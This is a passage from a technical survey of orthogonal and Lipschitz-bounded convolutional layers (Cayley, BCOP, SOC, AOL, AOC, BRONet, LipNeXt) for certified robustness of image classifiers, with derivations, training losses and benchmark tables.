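2. Each output channel is a sum of filtered input channels. By the convolution theorem, the m outputs at frequency k depend only on the m inputs at the same frequency, Y[k] = H[k] · X[k], where H[k] is an m × m matrix.
3. List the coordinates by frequency instead of by channel. Reordering doesn't change singular values either. The layer's large matrix now has the n² matrices H[k] along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
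4. If H[k] stretches some vector by a factor s, the whole layer stretches the same vector by s when all other frequencies are zero. Vectors at different frequencies are perpendicular. The singular values of the layer are therefore those of all the matrices H[k] together.

The layer is orthogonal exactly when H[k]* · H[k] = I at every frequency k, where * denotes the conjugate transpose. The Parseval network constraint WWᵀ = I only approximates this condition. With 64 channels and 32 × 32 images, the kernel matrix W has 64 singular values, while the layer has 65,536.

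Computing the singular values this way takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with (n²m)³ for decomposing the layer's large matrix directly. In the example with 64 channels, that matrix would fill about 17 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and decomposing it would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, compared with 3 × 10⁸ for the faster method. Sedghi and colleagues implement the faster method in two lines of Python.

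They used the result to limit gains during training by periodically clipping every singular value above a chosen limit. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a residual network's error on clean images from 6.2% to 5.3%. But clipping turns a 3 × 3 kernel into one as large as the image, and cutting it back to 3 × 3 changes the singular values again. Enforcing a tight limit therefore takes many rounds of clipping and cutting.

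### Zero padding and stride

A wave that reaches the edge of a zero-padded image does not continue on the other side, so the filter no longer returns the same wave. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes that the convolution then no longer splits into separate frequencies. The error is often small. For example, the filter [1, 1, 1] has a worst-case gain of 3 with circular padding, compared with 2.88 with zero padding on a signal of 8 samples and 2.99 on one of 32. Because the error shrinks as the input grows, *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses the circular version as an approximation for large images.

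In a strided layer, such as AlexNet's first, the filters move s pixels at a time. There are then 1/s² as many matrices, each with s² times as many columns. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) derives this by reordering the columns of the large matrix, which leaves the singular values unchanged.

### A flat response in one channel

With one input and one output channel, H[k] is a single number, and the layer is orthogonal only if |H[k]| = 1 at every frequency. Unser and Ducotterd (2024), in *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks*, proved that a small filter with this property can only shift its input and possibly flip its sign.

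Suppose that a filter h with finitely many weights has a gain of 1 at every frequency. It then preserves the length of every signal, and a linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles. Two signals that each contain a single 1, at different positions, are perpendicular. The filter's outputs for them are two shifted copies of h, so these must be perpendicular as well:

Σ h[m] · h[m + d] = 0 for every shift d other than 0.

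Let h[a] be the first nonzero weight and h[b] the last. If a and b differ, the two copies overlap at a single position when d = b − a, and the sum is h[a] · h[b], which isn't zero. So a and b must be the same, and the filter has only one nonzero weight, which is 1 or −1. The same proof works for images if "first" and "last" refer to reading order, row by row.

The filter has to be small compared with the signal. On a signal of four samples with circular padding, the filter [1, 1, 1, −1]/2 has a gain of exactly 1 at all four frequencies, because its shifted copies overlap at both ends.

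By the theorem, no blur or edge detector can be an orthogonal layer by itself. A small orthogonal convolution needs several channels to treat frequencies differently.

### Parseval filter banks

The simplest example is the Haar pair, [1, 1]/2 and [1, −1]/2, whose squared gains add up to 1 at every frequency.

| Signal | Gain of [1, 1]/2 | Gain of [1, −1]/2 | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
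| Wave that repeats every 4 samples | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Alternating signs | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Together the outputs still contain the whole input, because adding them gives it back:

(x[n] + x[n − 1])/2 + (x[n] − x[n − 1])/2 = x[n].

White noise with standard deviation σ in the input has standard deviation σ/√2 in each output, so the two outputs together contain as much noise energy as the input.

A Parseval filter bank is the general case, with N input channels, M ≥ N output channels and H(ω)* · H(ω) = I at every frequency ω. Unser and Ducotterd show that this condition holds exactly when the bank can be undone by flipping every filter, swapping the roles of inputs and outputs, and running the signals back through.

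They also give an easy recipe for building such banks. It makes p shifted copies of every input channel, divides them by √p, and multiplies the vector of values at each position by an orthogonal matrix. The scaled copies together have the same Euclidean norm as the input, and the orthogonal matrix preserves that norm. With one channel, p = 2 and the matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]/√2, the recipe produces the Haar pair.

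The Parseval networks of 2017 also copy every window and divide by the square root of the number of copies. If a 3 × 3 layer had nine times as many output channels as input channels, its kernel matrix would be square, and orthonormal rows would make the layer preserve the length of its input exactly. But the number of channels would then grow ninefold at every layer, which the constructions below avoid.

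### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, make the matrix at each frequency orthogonal with a formula from 1846. Their layer works as follows:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the trainable weights, which gives a square matrix W[k] at each frequency.
2. Compute A = W[k] − W[k]*. This matrix is skew-Hermitian, meaning that A* = −A.
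3. Compute Q[k] = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.
4. Multiply the Fourier transform of the input by Q[k] at each frequency and transform the result back into an image.

The eigenvalues of a skew-Hermitian matrix are purely imaginary, and its eigenvectors are perpendicular. The third step keeps the eigenvectors and turns each eigenvalue iθ into (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ). The numerator and denominator have equal magnitude, so every new eigenvalue has magnitude 1 and every singular value of Q[k] is 1. The inverse always exists because 1 + iθ is never zero.

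On a long one-channel signal, the Cayley transform turns the skew-symmetric filter with weights 1/4, 0 and −1/4 into a filter with a middle weight of 0.79, neighbours of 0.42 and −0.42, and then 0.10 on both sides. The weights shrink about fourfold with each step but never reach zero. This follows from the flat-response theorem, because the filter has a gain of 1 at every frequency and is not a shift. Keeping only the three middle weights would give gains between 0.79 and 1.16.

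The Cayley transform never produces an eigenvalue of −1, since (1 − iθ)/(1 + iθ) only approaches −1 as θ grows. Luo and colleagues list this as a general limitation of the transform. With one channel and an even number of samples, it excludes even a shift by one sample, because that shift multiplies the alternating wave by −1. Multiplying Q by a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s would remove this limitation, but gradient descent can't be used to choose among such matrices. Trockman and Kolter tried random ones and saw no improvement.

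Layers whose numbers of inputs and outputs differ need a rectangular version. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes one that splits a tall weight matrix into a square part U and a remainder V. It sets A = U − Uᵀ + VᵀV and stacks two blocks, (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) and −2V(I + A)⁻¹. The VᵀV term compensates for the energy that goes to the extra outputs. The resulting layer preserves length if it has at least as many outputs as inputs; otherwise, its gain is only guaranteed to be at most 1.

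The Cayley layer does not support stride directly, because dropping positions is not invertible. Trockman and Kolter instead turn each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, which halves the height and width without losing information. Most of the computation is inverting n² matrices, which takes on the order of n²c³ operations for an n × n input with c channels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels needs 49 times as many inversions as one of 32 × 32.

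### Projectors and shifts

Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP), which Li and colleagues published in 2019, builds a small kernel directly, without a Fourier transform. Unser and Ducotterd describe its basic block. Let P be a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying in some subspace and erases the rest. The block splits the channels at every pixel into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, shifts the inside part by one pixel, and adds the two together again. At frequency ω its response is

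H(ω) = (I − P) + e^(−iω) · P.

The two parts are perpendicular and the shift only changes the phase of one of them, so the block preserves length at every frequency.

The Haar pair appears again with two channels and the projector P = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]/2. The block filters a signal in the first channel with [1, 1]/2 to give the first output and with −[1, −1]/2 to give the second. Although the block only shifts part of the signal by one sample, the first output keeps mostly low frequencies and the second mostly high ones.

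BCOP alternates horizontal-shift and vertical-shift blocks and merges them all into one kernel. A 3 × 3 kernel needs two blocks of each type, plus an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels. The merged kernel is orthogonal for images of any size, whereas the Cayley formula guarantees orthogonality only for the image size it was computed on.

A projector's rank, the dimension of the subspace it projects onto, is a whole number, so small gradient steps cannot change it. BCOP avoids this limitation by doubling the number of channels and forcing half of them to zero. The projector's rank is then fixed in the doubled space, but its effect on the original channels can vary.

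For one-dimensional signals, products of such blocks can produce every small Parseval filter bank with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The factorisation theorem behind this result fails in two dimensions, so BCOP can't produce some orthogonal convolutions for images. Unser and Ducotterd don't think this matters much in a neural network, where many other design choices are arbitrary.

### The exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution

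Skew Orthogonal Convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, also starts from a skew-symmetric convolution A but uses the exponential series

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The matrix exponential maps an eigenvalue iθ to e^(iθ), which also has magnitude 1. For θ = π the result is −1, an eigenvalue that the Cayley transform can't produce.

A computer can sum only finitely many terms of the series, so the layer is not quite orthogonal. If A has a spectral norm of 1, the layer's gain can fall to 0.972 when the series stops at A³ and to 0.994 when it stops at A⁴. When it stops at A⁶, the gain can rise to 1.00015.

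The original version applies the filter A to the image repeatedly and adds up the results, without ever computing the kernel of exp(A). Every image therefore needs several convolutions, and training requires storing all the intermediate results. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of orthogonal layers, instead computes the kernel of the exponential once after each update. The layer then needs one convolution per image and stores one result. However, the merged kernel is larger: a 3 × 3 filter with terms up to A⁶ gives a 13 × 13 kernel. Common software is fastest on small kernels, so the gain in speed is limited. The main benefit is lower memory use, which allows larger networks and batches.

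Boissin and colleagues also point out that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding while the original program pads with zeros, and that the effect on the Lipschitz constant is hard to determine. In the repeated version, however, zero padding only removes the entries of the filter's large matrix that link pixels across the edge. The entry that links pixel i to pixel j is the negative of the one that links j to i, so the matrix stays skew-symmetric and its full exponential is still orthogonal. This doesn't hold if the program merges the series into one kernel and pads only once.

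### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL), by Prach and Lampert (2022), guarantee only that no singular value exceeds 1. Let M be the large matrix of the convolution and G = MᵀM the table of overlaps between its columns. For each column i, add up the absolute overlaps with all columns, including itself:

rᵢ = Σ |Gᵢⱼ|, summed over j.

Then divide column i by √rᵢ. To see why this works, use the fact that 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ²:

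‖Mx‖² = Σ Gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σ |Gᵢⱼ|(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σ rᵢxᵢ².

Dividing each column by √rᵢ cancels the rᵢ on the right-hand side, so the output's norm never exceeds the input's. With circular padding, all positions of an input channel have the same rᵢ, so a convolution needs only one divisor per input channel.

This divisor depends on the overlaps, unlike the fixed divisor of a Parseval network. For the filter [0, 1, 0], the overlaps add up to 1, so the filter keeps its gain of 1, which the Parseval divisor would reduce to 0.58. For [1, 1, 1]/√3, they add up to 3, and the divisor √3 reduces the peak gain to exactly 1. The rescaling can shrink a filter more than necessary. For [1, 2, −2], the divisor is √17, or 4.12, but the peak gain is 3.67, so the rescaled filter peaks at 0.89.

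AOL does not raise small gains, such as the zero in the frequency response of [1, 1, 1]/√3. Boissin and colleagues use a multi-step version of AOL with a tighter divisor. They also use AOL to normalise the filter A in SOC, and report that this reduces the iterations needed from six to three or four. Stopping that early can only lower the gain, so the bound still holds.

### Adaptive orthogonal convolution

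Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), the default in Orthogonium, adds stride to BCOP. It uses the one case in which an orthonormal kernel matrix is enough to make the convolution orthogonal, when the stride equals the kernel size. The shifted copies of a filter then don't overlap, so if the kernel matrix has orthonormal rows, the convolution does too.

AOC applies a BCOP kernel with stride 1, then such a non-overlapping kernel with the desired stride, and merges the two into a single kernel. For a 3 × 3 layer with stride 2, both kernels can be 2 × 2. AOC chooses the number of channels between them so that the merged kernel stays orthogonal. Otherwise, a kernel that adds channels followed by one that removes them could erase some of the signal unevenly.

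Both parts need ordinary orthogonal matrices, and Orthogonium offers five ways to compute them. One is the Björck–Bowie iteration, which repeats the update rule of Parseval networks with β = 1/2 until it converges. With this β, one step changes a singular value of 1 + e to about 1 − 1.5e², so an error of 0.01 falls to 0.00015. Boissin and colleagues report that 12 to 25 repetitions are enough in practice.

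The library includes other parts that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs. It replaces batch normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its MaxMin activation sorts the values of two channels into a larger and a smaller one, which preserves the norm of the input, while a ReLU sets negative values to zero. If half of a signal's energy were in negative values at every layer, ten ReLUs would shrink its norm 32-fold.

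Boissin and colleagues test their layers by building each convolution's full matrix for 8 × 8 images and computing its singular values, which may differ from 1 by at most 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. If 28 layers all had a spectral norm of 1.005, the product bound would be 1.15. With these tests, they also found a mistake in other researchers' published code. The HouseHolder activation function lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the claimed bound could be too small by a factor of 32.

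### When an orthogonal convolution exists

The library also rejects settings where no orthogonal convolution exists, following a 2022 paper by Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet. With circular padding, counting dimensions is enough to find these settings. Let a layer have C input channels, D output channels, k × k kernels and stride s, where s divides the image size.

- For the layer to preserve the length of every input, it needs at least as many output values as input values, so D ≥ s²C. It also needs k ≥ s, because otherwise some pixels would lie in no window at all.
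- If D ≤ s²C, the layer can at best have orthonormal rows. The D filters at one position must then be perpendicular vectors in a window with k²C values, so D ≤ k²C.

These conditions are also sufficient, because a kernel that acts only on non-overlapping blocks can meet them. AlexNet's first layer, for example, has 3 input channels, a stride of 4 and 96 filters of 11 × 11. Since 96 is more than 4² × 3 = 48, an orthogonal layer of the same shape could preserve every image's length.

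Zero padding is much more restrictive, because a layer with stride 1 then preserves length only if it reduces to a 1 × 1 convolution. A single nonzero pixel in the middle of an image produces output over k × k positions. At an edge, part of that output falls outside the image, so the length stays the same only if the corresponding weights are zero. Applying this to all four edges leaves only the middle weight of each filter. A larger BCOP or AOC kernel with zero padding therefore loses some energy at the edges. It still can't amplify any input, because the peak gain remains an upper bound with zero padding.

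### Speed, memory and stride

| Construction | Singular values | Extra work in training | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | All 1 | n² matrix inversions and a Fourier transform of every image | By rearranging pixels |
| BCOP | All 1 | One kernel per update | Not in the original |
| SOC, original | 1, apart from the cut-off series | Several convolutions per image, all stored | Not directly |
| SOC, Orthogonium | 1, apart from the cut-off series | One larger kernel per update | Yes |
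| AOL, Orthogonium | At most 1 | One rescaling per update | Yes |
| AOC | All 1 | One kernel per update | Yes |

Methods that build a kernel once per update have an advantage with large batches, because the time needed to build it does not depend on the number of images. On ImageNet with batches of 256, Boissin and colleagues found that AOC took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution. Trockman and Kolter found their Cayley layer substantially slower than an ordinary convolution but faster than earlier orthogonal layers in most practical settings. Each group timed its own layer, so the results are not directly comparable. AOC's advantage should be greatest on large images, where the Cayley layer needs many more inversions. Later certified networks also use other constructions, such as block reflectors and optimisation along the set of orthogonal matrices.

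### Noise in an orthogonal network

An orthogonal layer that preserves length neither amplifies nor shrinks a perturbation, whether random or adversarial. It therefore cannot remove noise, unlike the blur that Heravi and colleagues applied to noisy images. Tsuzuku and colleagues' objection that Parseval training stops a layer from weakening useless features applies in full to such a layer.

The rest of the network can still remove noise, and an orthogonal layer can prepare the signal for that. In the Haar pair, faint sample-to-sample fluctuations appear as small values in the second output. Moving all values in that output towards zero by a fixed amount and then inverting the filter bank weakens the fluctuations but keeps most of a large edge. Neither the shrinkage nor the inversion can enlarge a perturbation.

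Unser and Ducotterd trained denoisers for this task with eight convolutional layers, 3 × 3 filters and 64 channels between layers. The last layer reduces the 64 channels to one image, so it has to discard information. They compared BCOP with spectral normalisation, which divides a layer by its spectral norm and so leaves most of its singular values below 1. They also compared ReLUs with learned activation functions. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels on 68 test photographs, where higher is better. The first row follows from the noise level alone.

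| Denoiser | Noise of σ = 5/255 | Noise of σ = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 28.1 |
| ReLU, spectral normalisation | 35.78 | 31.48 |
| ReLU, BCOP | 36.10 | 31.92 |
| Learned activations, spectral normalisation | 36.68 | 32.36 |
| Learned activations, BCOP | 36.86 | 32.55 |

BCOP was better in every comparison, by 0.2 to 0.4 decibels. The choice of activation function made a larger difference, up to 0.9 decibels.

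They then used the denoisers to reconstruct simulated magnetic resonance images from incomplete measurements, alternating between fitting the measurements and denoising. BCOP again did better than spectral normalisation in every test, by 0.01 to 0.39 decibels.

The Lipschitz bound also provides a stability guarantee for these reconstructions. Suppose the denoiser takes a weighted average of its input and the output of a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, with a weight of at most one half on the output. If two sets of measurements differ by a perturbation of length ε, the measurements predicted from their reconstructions then differ by at most ε. The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the image that the measurements miss. Covering them requires a denoiser with a constant strictly below 1, which must shrink the difference between any two images.

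## BRONet and LipNeXt: certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Orthogonal layers keep a network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, but useful certificates also need a training loss that rewards large margins. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced BRONet, an image classifier with a new kind of orthogonal convolution, in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) replaced convolutions with shifts in *LipNeXt* and trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

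### Rewarding margins during training

With L = 1, a certified radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, and rescaling the scores doesn't help. Once the scores change as steeply as L = 1 allows, the network can increase the margin only by moving its decision boundaries away from the images. Singla and co-authors argue that the softmax loss alone does too little to increase the margin this way, and Lai and colleagues adopt their argument.

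Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·c·L to the score of every incorrect class during training. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson moved this margin into an extra class, meaning "not certified", in their GloRo networks of 2021. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, where ε is the radius to certify. Suppose L = 1 and ε = 36/255, so the margin is about 0.2. If the network scores an image 1.0 for cat and 0.9 for dog, the extra class scores 1.1 and the network abstains. If dog scored only 0.7, the extra class would score 0.9 and the network would answer "cat" with a certificate. During training the extra class counts as a wrong answer, so the loss is low only when the correct class leads by more than √2·L·ε. LipNeXt uses a successor of this loss called EMMA, which adjusts the score of every incorrect class and changes the adjustments as training proceeds.

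Another approach, which Prach and Lampert used for their almost-orthogonal layers, adds an offset ξ and a temperature T to the softmax loss. It subtracts ξ from the correct class's score and divides all scores by T. If only one rival has a serious chance and the margin is m, the loss is

T · ln(1 + e^((ξ − m)/T)).

Each unit of extra margin lowers the loss by almost one unit while m is well below ξ, and by almost nothing once m is well above it. At m = 1 and T = 0.75, the loss falls at a rate of 0.21 per unit of margin with no offset and 0.79 with ξ = 2. The temperature T controls how gradual the transition is. As T approaches zero, the formula becomes the hinge loss, max(0, ξ − m), which Brau and colleagues derive directly from the certificate by setting ξ = √2·L·ε.

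### BRONet's block reflector

BRONet builds its orthogonal matrices with the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a matrix of trainable numbers with m rows and n columns. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the projector onto the subspace that V's columns span. It splits any vector into a part p inside that subspace and a perpendicular part q outside it, and W turns p + q into q − p. Reversing one of two perpendicular parts leaves the length unchanged, so W is orthogonal. W is called a block reflector because it acts like a mirror, except that it can reverse several directions at once.

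If V were square and invertible, its columns would span the whole space, so W would be −I for every V and training could not change it. Lai and colleagues therefore give V fewer columns than rows, usually a half or a quarter as many in their CIFAR networks. The formula then requires inverting only an n × n matrix, which takes less computation than inverting the m × m matrix in the Cayley transform.

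To make a convolution, BRONet applies the formula at each frequency k, as the Cayley layer does, and computes W[k] from V[k], the Fourier transform of a small trainable kernel. It pads the image with zeros first and crops the border from the output. Cropping cannot increase the output's norm, so the layer's gain never exceeds 1.

A layer with two channels shows how such reflections can treat frequencies differently. Let V consist of the filter [1] for the first channel and the difference filter [1, −1] for the second. For a constant signal the difference filter has zero gain, so V[k] = (1, 0), and W[k] only flips the sign of the first channel. For an alternating signal V[k] = (1, 2), which gives

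W[k] = [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]].

An alternating signal in the first channel therefore keeps 0.6 of its amplitude there and sends 0.8 to the second channel. Since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the layer separates the two signals without losing energy.

A block reflector is symmetric, so a single layer cannot produce every orthogonal convolution. Rotating two channels by 90 degrees, for example, takes two reflections. But the formula is exact and needs no iteration. Another method, LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training), computes a matrix square root at each frequency by Newton's method. When Lai and colleagues started it from common random weights, it had not produced an orthogonal layer after 50 iterations.

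The choice of orthogonal layer made little difference to accuracy. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same CIFAR-10 architecture, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for the block reflector. They had enough memory for only two LOT layers, compared with twelve block reflector layers. Skew orthogonal convolution, also with twelve layers, reached 78.2%. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 78% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so this comparison does not establish which of the best layers is most accurate.

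BRONet's first convolution, and six more in the ImageNet version, are not constrained to be orthogonal. The training loss keeps their gain down, but the certificate still has to include their spectral norms. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate these norms, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it too early makes the certified radius too large.

### The logit-annealing loss

Singla and co-authors had trained orthogonal networks by subtracting a multiple of the margin from the softmax loss whenever the prediction was correct. Lai and colleagues found that this term switches on abruptly when an image crosses the decision boundary, and that its slope with respect to the predicted probability grows without limit as that probability approaches 1, so a few confident images can dominate an update.

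Their own loss reduces the weight of images that already have a large margin:

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · ln p.

Here p is the softmax probability of the correct class after applying the offset ξ and temperature T. (Scores before the softmax are called logits, hence the name.) Most experiments use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With these values, if only one other class has a non-negligible score, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.65 at a margin of 0.2, 0.31 at a margin of 1, and 0.03 at a margin of 2. Training therefore concentrates increasingly on images with smaller margins.

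The motivation is that a network with a small Lipschitz constant L has limited capacity and can't give every image a large margin. Lai and colleagues support this with a theorem that gives a lower limit on the average margin loss, which lies between 0 and 1. But the limit subtracts twice a complexity term, which they can bound only by L/τ times the average norm of the images, where τ is the required margin. If CIFAR images have a norm of about 30, then with L = 1 and τ = 2 the lower limit is below −29, so the theorem doesn't constrain the loss in real training. Their experiments are better evidence. In one, no training image reached a margin above 2, even when they increased the bonus for margins.

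On CIFAR-100, the annealing loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, compared with 0.258 for the softmax loss and 0.275 for the softmax loss with the margin bonus. Its effect at large radii was less consistent. For the smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at every radius tested.

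### Optimising orthogonal matrices directly

BRONet, like the earlier constructions, computes its orthogonal matrices from unconstrained parameters by a formula. LipNeXt instead stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and changes them only in ways that keep them orthogonal. One update of such a matrix X works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
2. Form the skew-symmetric matrix A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2.
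3. Replace X by X · exp(−ηA), where η sets the size of the step.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the update just rotates X by a small angle. Hu and colleagues combine this with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each entry of the update by a running average of its past size. Mirrored entries of A always have equal size, so the rescaled matrix is still skew-symmetric. (The paper's pseudocode omits the multiplication by Xᵀ, without which the update would generally not be skew-symmetric.)

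Skew orthogonal convolution uses the same exponential, but applies it to the whole weight. In LipNeXt, the exponential contains only one small training step, so a few terms of its series are enough. If the norm of the step, meaning the root of the sum of its squared entries, is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues stop at the squared term. For an eigenvalue iθ, the truncated series has a gain of

√((1 − θ²/2)² + θ²) = √(1 + θ⁴/4).

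A skew-symmetric matrix of norm 0.05 has θ of at most 0.035, so a step can raise the gain by at most about 0.0000002. A thousand such steps would add at most about 0.0002. To keep these errors from accumulating, the training program computes a singular value decomposition at the end of each epoch and sets every singular value back to 1.

Hu and colleagues also pull the weights halfway back towards an earlier version every few steps, a common way to stabilise training. They do this by returning to the earlier matrix and applying half the sum of the updates made since then. They don't average the two matrices directly because the result may not be orthogonal; the average of I and −I, for example, is zero. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either this step or the periodic reset lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than one point.

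LipNeXt uses only ordinary matrix products and shifts, so it can be trained in bfloat16, a compact number format that modern processors handle quickly. BRONet uses complex numbers for its Fourier transforms, so it cannot take full advantage of such formats. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. But rounding to bfloat16 can change a weight by up to 0.4%, so a strict guarantee requires either more precise weights at test time or an allowance for the rounding error.

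### Shifts in place of convolutions

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update rule that acts directly on a convolution kernel and keeps the convolution's gain at or below 1. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by mixing channels with orthogonal matrices and moving information between pixels with fixed shifts. They start from the flat-response theorem, under which a small one-channel filter that preserves its input's norm can only shift the input and possibly flip its sign.

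At every pixel, a LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R. It then shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, one sixteenth in each of the four directions, leaves the rest in place, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Without the shifts, R and Rᵀ would cancel. Finally, the block multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M, adds an offset and applies an activation function.

Hu and colleagues call the design convolution-free, but with circular padding the linear part of the block is mathematically still a convolution. If the shift goes in only one direction, the steps from R to Rᵀ are BCOP's basic block, in which the projector P selects the components to shift. LipNeXt fixes the rank of P, which BCOP can vary, and places an activation function after each block instead of merging several blocks into one kernel. LipNeXt is therefore new mainly in how it learns and computes these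 layers.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended on the proportion of channels shifted. With no shifts, it was 62.2%, because pixels could interact only in the final pooling step. It was 85.0% with a quarter of the channels shifted and 79.0% with all of them shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about position. They also add a trainable number to each pixel position at the start of each block. Adding the same numbers to x and x + δ does not change their difference, so this does not affect the Lipschitz constant.

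The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels, 75% by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. The scattering transform uses the same operation on complex signals. Unlike a ReLU, the absolute value has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it doesn't shrink small perturbations. With β = 0.5, β-Abs is closely related to MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first and rotating back gives max(a, b) and min(a, b).

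At the end of the network, a pooling step computes the Euclidean length of each channel over all positions. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so this step also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

LipNeXt takes its name and general design from recent image networks influenced by transformers, but it has no attention layers. An attention layer combines its inputs with weights that depend on those inputs, so its gain can grow without limit as the inputs grow. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

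### Certified accuracy on four datasets

The table combines results from both papers, in per cent. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The three right-hand columns give certified robust accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. BRONet was trained with the annealing loss, and "synthetic" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

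| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21M | None | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL (2022) | 136M | None | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | None | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | None | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | None | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
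| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | Synthetic | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | Synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | None | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | None | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | Synthetic | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | Synthetic | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
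| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | None | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | None | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | None | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | Synthetic | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | None | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | None | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

At similar sizes and without extra data, LipNeXt beat BRONet on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 points at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Both were well behind AOL at 108/255, although AOL misclassified many more clean images. In Hu and colleagues' table, SLL also beat their network at 108/255, certifying 47.1% of CIFAR-10 images with a different kind of layer, although they name AOL as the only network in the comparison that beat theirs on any measure.

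On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of 3 points at 36/255, comparing their largest network with BRONet without synthetic images. BRONet with synthetic images is 0.5 points behind, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points.

They also trained separate ImageNet networks for a radius of 1, about seven times as large as 36/255. The two-billion-parameter version certified 22.4% of test images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, 16 points lower than for the same architecture trained at 36/255.

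### Network size and training data

Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters without adding data raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which the margins a large network achieves on its training images don't carry over to new ones. On a larger dataset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to 64 layers, but going to 128 brought no further gain.

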